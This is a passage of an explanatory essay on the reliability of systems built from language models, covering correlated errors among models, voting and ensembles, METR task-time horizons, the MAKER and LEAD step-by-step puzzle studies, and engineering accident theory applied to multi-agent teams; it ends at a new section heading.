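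When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models were also more likely to agree on their errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. An engineer who buys models from two suppliers may therefore get less diversity than expected.

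Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A wrong option may seem plausible to every model, or the official answer may be wrong. Better models also make fewer mistakes overall, so the finding doesn't mean that they make more joint mistakes in total. And if two models give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they give different answers on the other 40%, where a program that compared them would at least detect that something was wrong.

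*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, and that greater reliability has to come from better models or from giving models access to the legal sources.

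That conclusion slightly understates the benefit of voting. The 15 models ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% in accuracy, and each had one vote, so the weaker models could outvote the stronger ones. The vote still did much better than the average model, which got about 75% right, and it beat 11 of the 15. But 15 independent models of average accuracy would have reached about 98%, so shared mistakes prevented most of the possible gain.

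Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer but cannot pick out the right answers. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair in ways that no vote among models could correct. Several depended on a document that the models did not receive, one concerned a ruling too recent for their training data, and one contained an answer option that contradicted itself.

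### What thirty models are worth

With numerical estimates, it is possible to calculate how much correlation takes away. Suppose that *n* models estimate the same quantity, that each estimate has an error with variance σ² and no overall bias, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

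variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²)/n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Independent estimates have *r* = 0, and the variance of their average is σ² divided by their number. The number of independent estimates that would be as accurate as the *n* correlated ones is therefore

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.5, no group of models, however large, is worth more than two independent ones.

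In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured *r* with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of hard-to-find quantities, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models and measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high had an error of 1. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.591. Thirty such models are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65, independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.69. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty such answers are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones.

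The formula fits the groups' results. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at best. If the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. On each question, the copies' answers varied independently but around the wrong value, much as Eckhardt and Lee's programs fail independently on an input that is hard for all of them. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, though this explained only about a sixth of the shared error.

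Fortuna and Bertalanič tested small models that anyone can download, with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact correlations may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The correlations also depend on the task. Answers to Fermi questions rely on a model's information about the world, which is the same in every run. An extractor that occasionally swaps two digits makes more random mistakes, so repetition would help it much more.

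Forecasts of real events show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which by the formula makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, the 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus an outcome of 0 or 1. Three forecasters who always say something close to 50% will all be about 0.5 too low when an event happens and about 0.5 too high when it does not, so their errors will be strongly correlated even if their forecasts have nothing else in common.

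### Making the components differ

One way to reduce shared mistakes is to choose models for their differences as well as their accuracy. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tested this with 12 models that judged medical statements true or false. On their measure, models of the same family had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, and models of different families about 0.4 to 0.5. Their method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one that provides the most new information about the right answer. The best group had five models and was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a group chosen by accuracy alone.

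Choosing models just for being different worked less well, since large differences between models often come from some of them being inaccurate. A rival method that penalised similarity soon added models that were right only two-thirds of the time, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

Turkmen and colleagues also proved that correlation leaves a floor which no number of models can remove. In their analysis, every question has a difficulty that affects all the models, and each model adds some random variation of its own. With enough models the random variation cancels out, and the majority is wrong on exactly those questions so difficult that each model is more likely to be wrong than right. If every pair of models has the same correlation ρ and every model is wrong with probability ε, this happens with probability

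floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With models that are wrong 20% of the time and a correlation of 0.55, the average in the medical test, the floor is about 13%. An infinite committee would remove only about a third of the errors.

Mixing models had a modest effect on the Fermi questions too. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than that of teams made of copies of a single model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Adding other models may therefore help little or not at all when an engineer already knows which one is best at a job. A mixture is still a sensible way to avoid relying on a poor model when nobody knows which is best, since nearly every mixture beat the average of the single-model teams built from its members.

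Varying one model's instructions takes fewer resources than using several models. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent in a mixed team a different method for breaking the problem down, which reduced the team's error by 4.6%. The reduction was not statistically significant after they adjusted for the chance that one of their six comparisons would succeed by luck. Another set of instructions had the models list the factors in an estimate and leave the multiplication to a calculator. The estimates became much worse because the models chose the wrong factors, which the calculator then multiplied correctly. Making the models' word choice more random increased the spread of the answers more than fourfold but changed the team's error by only about 1%.

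Varied instructions should help more when a mistake comes from the input's format than when it comes from errors or gaps in the model's knowledge. Paul Ammann and John Knight proposed a similar method for ordinary software in *Data Diversity* (1988), in which one program processes several equivalent forms of the same input. An extractor that ignores the brackets around a loss might read the figure correctly if the accounts used a minus sign instead. Changing the format would not give a model information it lacks, such as how many piano tuners there are.

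Letting agents discuss their answers does not make up for a lack of independence. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's teams, agents read each other's estimates and revised their own over two rounds. The spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared barely changed. In many teams, most agents ended up giving exactly the same number, but this agreement was not a sign of accuracy. Agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much.

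None of these methods gives the components new evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest looking up reference values for each question, though they did not test this, and Manrique and colleagues recommend giving legal models the statutes. In the assistant, a verifier might catch a mistake that every extractor makes by checking whether the year's profits and losses add up to the change in the company's reserves, because this check uses different figures.

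## Errors over long chains of steps

At 95% accuracy per step, Voss's customer-support agent fails about a third of the time over eight steps. In 2023 talks, LeCun applied the same arithmetic to the tokens of a single answer. Suppose each new token has a probability *e* of making the answer unacceptable, and no later token can correct it. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still acceptable is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is acceptable 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never is. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign of the models.

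The argument's weak point is its assumption that the model never recovers from a mistake. A model may detect and correct an error a few lines later, as o3 did when it wrote a second program to check its first. Models that reason at length before answering also tend to be more accurate than models that answer at once. If every token carried a fixed risk of irreversible failure, thousands of extra tokens would make them less accurate. Reliability therefore depends on how often a mistake remains in the final answer, which can be far less often than the model makes one.

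### The half-life of a task

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied a similar argument to whole tasks in his 2025 essay *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He used measurements by METR, an organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and then tests which of those tasks AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

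Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, however much it has already done. Its success rate would then decline like the number of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample:

probability of success = 2^(−t/T)

where *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the 50% horizon. A task twice as long as *T* succeeds a quarter of the time. Solving for *t* gives the longest task that an agent can do with a success rate of *r*, which is T × log₂(1/r). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the results are:

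| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

If the model is right, an agent that succeeds at day-long tasks half the time is dependable only for very short ones. But nobody has measured the values in the bottom rows of the table. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

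The available measurements fit a constant hazard rate only roughly. In its first paper on time horizons, published in 2025, METR found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard rate implies about a third. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, it always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had had an even chance on every run, it would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64.

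Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. By contrast, with a constant hazard rate, a 30-minute task would have ten times as many chances to go wrong as a three-minute one.

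So an agent's chance of success depends a good deal on what a task contains as well as on how long it is. Engineers can therefore find out which kinds of task an agent nearly always completes and give it only those. But they can't use Ord's formula to predict how reliable an agent will be on a particular kind of task.

### Models misled by their own mistakes

The hazard rate may also rise as a task goes on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The models had the plan and all the information they needed, so they could only fail in execution. Their accuracy at each step still declined as the number of steps grew.

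Part of the decline came from the length of the text the models had to process. Sinha and colleagues tested for another cause by putting wrong answers into the record of each model's earlier turns. Models made more new mistakes when this record contained more wrong answers. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

The series formula therefore overestimates the reliability of a model with this weakness, because it assumes that steps fail independently. But Sinha and colleagues also used the formula to show that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). At 99% accuracy this is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. An improvement of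 less than one percentage point, which would look like stagnation on a test of single steps, makes the task the model can complete ten times as long.

### What agents complete now

Time horizons have grown very quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's 50% horizons as about four minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. If its 80% horizon was still about a fifth of its 50% horizon, it was around two and a half hours.

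In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its researchers still faced this problem in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled a report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

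OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks from its own researchers that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they completed 35%, up from 13%. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

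These figures allow a rough check on Ord's model. With a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would mean 21% on the longer ones, but the agents achieved 35%. In March, the model would have predicted 5%, and they achieved 13%. Researchers may have given the agents only the long tasks that looked suitable, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because agents keep succeeding at the easy ones as they get longer, which keeps the average success rate above the model's prediction.

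Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the OpenAI figures to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. The contrast is large. METR credited a model released in February with a 50% chance of completing 12-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents were below 50% on much shorter ones in October. But the hours are not quite comparable, because METR times contractors who are new to a project and says that an experienced employee would probably need less time. METR's tasks are also self-contained and scored by a program, and it has found that agents do worse on messier work. OpenAI's figures are the better guide for an agent that has to work out what a colleague wants.

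All these measurements concern single agents that largely manage their own work. An assembly can instead divide a long task into very short ones and check each one.

### One move at a time

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the longest chain of steps that a system of language models has completed without an error. The system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 10 disks need about a thousand moves and 20 need 1,048,575. Leading models of 2025 that wrote out the whole solution in one response usually managed five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

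MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each call supplies a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The model receives no other past moves, so it can't lose track of a long history or imitate mistakes in it.

For each move, an ordinary program collects answers until one of them has *k* more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly. The program then includes the new position from the winning answer in the call for the next move.

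The program also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, a step Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. Engineers often write software to repair badly formatted answers, but in early experiments bad formatting tended to be a sign of confused reasoning. In one long response, the model kept trying to move disk 2 out from under disk 1 and contradicted itself about the rules until it reached its limit of 2,048 tokens. About 10% of responses longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around 0.1% of shorter ones.

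### The arithmetic of the vote

Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *a* wrong votes, it must contain *a* + *k* right ones, so its probability is p^(a+k) × (1 − p)^a. Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer wins, and the probability of that sequence is p^a × (1 − p)^(a+k). The first probability divided by the second is (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever the value of *a*. Every way for the right answer to win therefore has a mirror image that is less likely by the same factor, and the probability of choosing correctly is

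1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For all *s* steps to be correct, the vote has to succeed *s* times in a row. By the series formula, the probability of that is

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If *p* is 0.99, each extra vote of required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. For the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, the result is:

| Lead required (*k*) | Wrong decisions | Chance of no error in the whole task |
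|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

One more vote turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. The series formula still applies, but *p* is now the probability that the vote is correct instead of the model, and voting can bring *p* close enough to one that a chain of a million steps is likely to succeed.

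The cost rises only slightly faster than the length of the task. To keep the overall chance of success at some target *t*, the expected number of wrong decisions, s × ((1 − p)/p)^k, has to stay below about ln(1/t). Taking logarithms gives

k ≈ (ln s − ln ln(1/t))/ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up to a whole number. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, a task 99 times as long needs a lead of just one more vote. On average each vote moves the right answer ahead by *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so a lead of *k* takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. The whole task needs about

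s × k/(2p − 1)

calls, which grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, that is about 4.3 million calls for a million moves. The votes on one move can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to *s*.

The cost stays low only if the steps are small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, only about one response in 23,000 would get them all right, the same odds that put Simon's watchmaker Tempus out of business. Two such responses would agree even less often. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, even under assumptions that favour assigning many moves to each call.

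### The 20-disk run

Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on a random sample of moves. Small models without extended reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones and were much cheaper for a task of this size. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times, which suggested that its errors were mostly random. From its error rate, they calculated that *k* = 3 would be enough for a 95% chance of success.

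The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The vote settled nearly every move within the first few responses, and the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after that. Even a weaker rule that accepted the first answer to receive three votes would have given a perfect solution.

Move 10,241 was an exception, as it took 18 rounds of voting. Under the rule, at least eight of those 18 votes must have been wrong. If each response had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, such a vote would practically never occur in a million moves. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model took the bottom disk on the third peg, number 14, for the top one. It therefore treated putting disk 13 there as a legal move, although disk 2 was on top.

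Luck may also have played a part. Two of the wrong answers contained the same illegal move, but one placed disk 13 at the beginning of the list and the other at the end. The program required an exact match, so it counted them as different answers rather than as two votes for the same move.

Red-flagging, which discards confused responses, removed few responses and barely changed the average error rate, but it prevented many of the cases in which the model went wrong twice on the same move. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves in the whole puzzle. Without red-flagging, these double errors were much more common, especially when software repaired the badly formatted answers.

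### What the puzzle made easy

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a strategy) from execution, and they tested only execution. Every call to the model included the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. Anyone who knows that rule could write a short program that solves the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they chose the puzzle to test whether language models can follow instructions without error over many steps.

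The puzzle also has no hidden information. After the first half-million moves, a list of 20 numbers contains everything the model needs to know about them, so forgetting the moves does no harm. METR gives a very different example of a long task, debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. An agent that forgot every earlier step would keep trying the same repair.

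Finally, the answers are short and exact, so a program can count how many match. The financial assistant's extractor could work as MAKER does, with each call extracting one figure and a vote deciding the result. The writer's drafts could be put to a vote only if a language model judged which ones meant the same thing, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest for such cases.

The researchers made a start on the missing part, dividing up a task automatically. In a preliminary experiment, they gave gpt-4.1-mini multiplication problems without instructions for splitting them. One set of agents proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, and a second set voted on the proposals. The system repeated this on each part down to a fixed depth. Other agents solved the smallest parts, and a further vote chose among the combined solutions. Accuracy rose above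 that of a single agent as the researchers required more votes, reaching 100% for multiplying two five-digit numbers and about 95% for two six-digit numbers.

That is encouraging, because the agents had to find the steps as well as carry them out. But multiplication splits neatly into smaller calculations, each with one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many important problems divide this way, and Ought's experiments on film reviews give some reason to doubt that many do.

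### Steps that are usually wrong

The same method fails on a much shorter puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbe (2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, which is played on a row of squares with *n* red checkers on the left, *n* blue ones on the right and an empty square between them. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump into it over one checker of the other colour. The aim is to swap the two groups, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for *n* = 13.

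As in MAKER's run, the prompt contained the strategy and each call produced one move and the new position. Models got much further this way than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and further than when they made as many moves as they could before restarting from the latest position. Models tended to do worse when shown more of their own work. Even solving a tiny version of the puzzle first, in the same response, made them worse at the full-sized one.

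But some moves were much harder than others. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each move wrong in fewer than 8% of attempts. On Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves, but from *n* = 12 upwards it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble at *n* = 15.

More votes can't correct such a move. If the model is right 45% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it only 12% of the time. At exactly 50%, the size of the lead makes no difference. Each call starts from the position that won the last vote, so a wrong position affects every later step. Pushkin and Abbe call this the no-recovery bottleneck. It is the same limit that Eckhardt and Lee found for programs that all tend to fail on the same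 inputs, but here a single difficult input makes the whole chain fail.

The models made simple copying mistakes. With *n* = 13, o4-mini chose the correct move all 50 times in one of its hardest positions, but wrote out the new position wrongly in 17 of those answers. It tended to leave out one checker from a long row of identical red ones, which made the board one square too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker instead. When Pushkin and Abbe gave o4-mini the move and asked it only to update the board, it did hardly better than when it had to choose the move as well. The disks in the Towers of Hanoi are easier to copy because they all have different numbers.

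This suggests simpler remedies than improving the vote. Pushkin and Abbe propose, but have not tested, numbering the checkers or the squares. An ordinary program could also update the board after the model chooses a move. MAKER's format check rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, and a similar check here would reject a board with the wrong number of squares. Pushkin and Abbe borrowed MAKER's voting rule for their comparison but not its format check, so their results show the limits of voting more clearly than those of MAKER as a whole. However, a format check would not catch errors that are in the correct format, such as an extractor recording a loss as a profit.

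### Looking ahead

Pushkin and Abbe's own remedy is to have the model predict the next eight moves, and the position after each, instead of just the next move. If its first move was a mistake, the later positions may stop making sense, which gives the model a chance to go back and correct that move.

LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) combines this with voting. For each move, it first collects eight one-move answers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they differ, it collects eight-move predictions, some starting from the current position and others from the positions one, two or (for GPT-5.2) three moves earlier. Each includes a prediction for the move in question, which counts as one vote. Voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

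A model can predict a hard move much more accurately if it starts a few moves earlier. With *n* = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only half the time when it started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. So the model could work out the move, but not reliably when it started there, as it would have to in a strictly one-step system.

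In the version of the paper dated March 2026, the proportions of puzzles solved without error were:

| Model | *n* | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 87% |
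| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

GPT-5.2's results are the clearest evidence that hard steps matter more than the length of the chain. Voting raised its success rate from 4% to 96% on a 288-move puzzle but left it at zero on a 255-move puzzle. LEAD solved most of the puzzles that voting could not, although o4-mini still failed on nearly half of those with *n* = 12.

LEAD can also miss repeated mistakes, because it looks ahead only when the first eight answers disagree. If a model makes the same mistake 90% of the time, all eight answers will share it in 43% of cases, and LEAD will accept them without further checks. If the model makes the mistake every time, LEAD will never detect it. LEAD has the same main advantages as MAKER: a known strategy, complete information and answers that a program can compare.

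Which steps are hard depends partly on the model. Pushkin and Abbe compared where four models made errors with *n* = 13, and found that the locations differed more between any two models than between two sets of runs of the same model. Two of the hardest moves for o4-mini were 150 and 168, near the end of the puzzle, whereas two of the hardest for GPT-5.2 were 16 and 17. Pushkin and Abbe therefore suggest combining models, but have not tried it. Models that pick the same wrong option in multiple-choice tests may still make errors at different steps in a long procedure, and on a hard step one vote from a different model could be more useful than many from the same one.

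## Faults in the connections between components

Voting and looking ahead make individual steps more reliable, but they cannot catch a fault that lies between two correct steps. Suppose the financial assistant's extractor lists revenue with the latest year first, as the filing does, but the calculator treats the first figure as the earliest. If revenue has risen from $100 million to $110 million, the calculator will report a fall of 9% instead of a rise of 10%. Both components do what their builders intended, and each would pass a test on its own. Running the extractor three times and taking a vote would produce the same correct figures in the same order. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes from such failures that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

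### The Mars Polar Lander

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, developed a theory of accidents around such failures. In her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. Engineers can't tell whether a valve is safe by examining it alone, because that depends on the plant around it. More reliable components therefore don't guarantee a safer system. Engineers also have to identify dangerous combinations of behaviour and make sure the system prevents them.

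One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that disappeared in December 1999 as it was about to land. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut down the engines. As SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* explains, tests showed that the sensors also gave a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, and the software was supposed to ignore such signals. But according to Dr. Dobb's, the written requirement did not describe them, so the software's designers did not properly allow for them. The software would have stopped the engines as soon as it started using the sensor data, 40 metres above the ground, and the lander would have hit the surface at 22 metres per second (about 50 miles per hour).

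NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that brief false signals would do no harm. Engineers had also corrected some wiring without repeating the full test of the legs. Nobody can confirm that a false signal caused the crash, because the lander sent no data during its descent. SpaceNews reported that the inquiry considered it the most probable cause, and almost certain if the lander got as far as firing its descent engines.

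Whether every component worked depends on the standard used. The sensors behaved as engineers expected, the software met its written requirement, and the engines would have responded to the software's commands. One could also say that the software was faulty because it failed to ignore signals it was meant to ignore. Either way, testing the software against its written requirement would not have revealed the problem. A few lines of code to discard the earlier signal would probably have fixed it.

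### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that engineers could always find such faults in time. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that they will occasionally happen however careful people are. In a complex system, components affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, so nobody has time to step in.

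Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other readings suggested that there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Perrow pointed out that alarms, backups and other safety devices add connections, and so can cause accidents as well as prevent them. He also saw a dilemma in running such a plant, because its complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while its tight coupling requires strict central control.

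Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied with examples of organisations that seemed to have solved this dilemma. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and fast-moving, yet they have few serious accidents. The Berkeley group attributed this to constant training, people watching one another's work, and authority that moves to whoever knows most about the problem; on a carrier, for example, even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing.

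Leveson was not convinced by either side. She objected, for example, that air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, because controllers keep planes far enough apart to leave time for corrections. This example therefore does little to refute Perrow, but it shows that designers can choose how tightly to couple a system. The financial assistant could be loosely coupled too, if a person had a day to read each report before the client received it.

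### One agent or several

This debate relied on case studies, since nobody can rebuild a nuclear plant with fewer connections to test the effect. Such experiments are much easier with AI agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the job among three agents and checks their work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct contact between agents.

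The researchers tested these five arrangements in 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks and up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every configuration had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. The table shows the single agents' average success rate and how much it changed with two of the teams.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
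|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

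Financial analysis suits a team because agents can work on its parts at the same time. One agent can look into regulation and news, another can read company filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, and a single agent needs only to look up the recipe, place the materials and make the object. Centralised teams gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and so used much of their budget on messages. This fits Ngo's claim that some tasks are hard to divide, but the financial results show that others are not.

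The fixed budget also made teams look worse than they might in practice. A single agent took about seven turns per task and a centralised team about 28, so each of the team's turns had to be much shorter. A company willing to pay for the extra communication might lose less. The results therefore measure whether a team is worth having within a fixed budget, not how many mistakes its connections cause.

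Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to bring no benefit once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the term for the effect in their model was no longer significant after they allowed for having only six sets of tasks (p = 0.105). The pattern also did not hold for office work, where decentralised teams improved on single agents by 5.6% even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. If it holds, the case for teams weakens as single agents improve, unless the tasks become harder too.

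### What the 17-fold figure measures

The same paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work resulted when errors spread or coordination broke down. They come from execution traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did on the way to an answer. Independent teams can't have failed 17 times as often as single agents, because single agents failed on about 53% of the tasks and even twice that rate would exceed 100%.

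Kim and colleagues report that teams' failure rates on final outcomes were about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. In the overall averages, the ratio is even lower for some teams. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agents' rate, while centralised teams failed on 53.7%, practically the same as single agents. The trace figures did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for efficiency and the other measures. They suggest that an orchestrator helps to contain errors, but they should not be used to calculate a system's reliability.

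In the traces, the rate of coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages or conflicts over who does what, was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised ones and 12.4% in hybrid ones. Single agents can't make such errors, but they left out information they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, and an orchestrator reduced this to 8.3%. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the general point that interaction between agents creates new kinds of failure and makes existing kinds more or less common.

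### Fourteen kinds of failure

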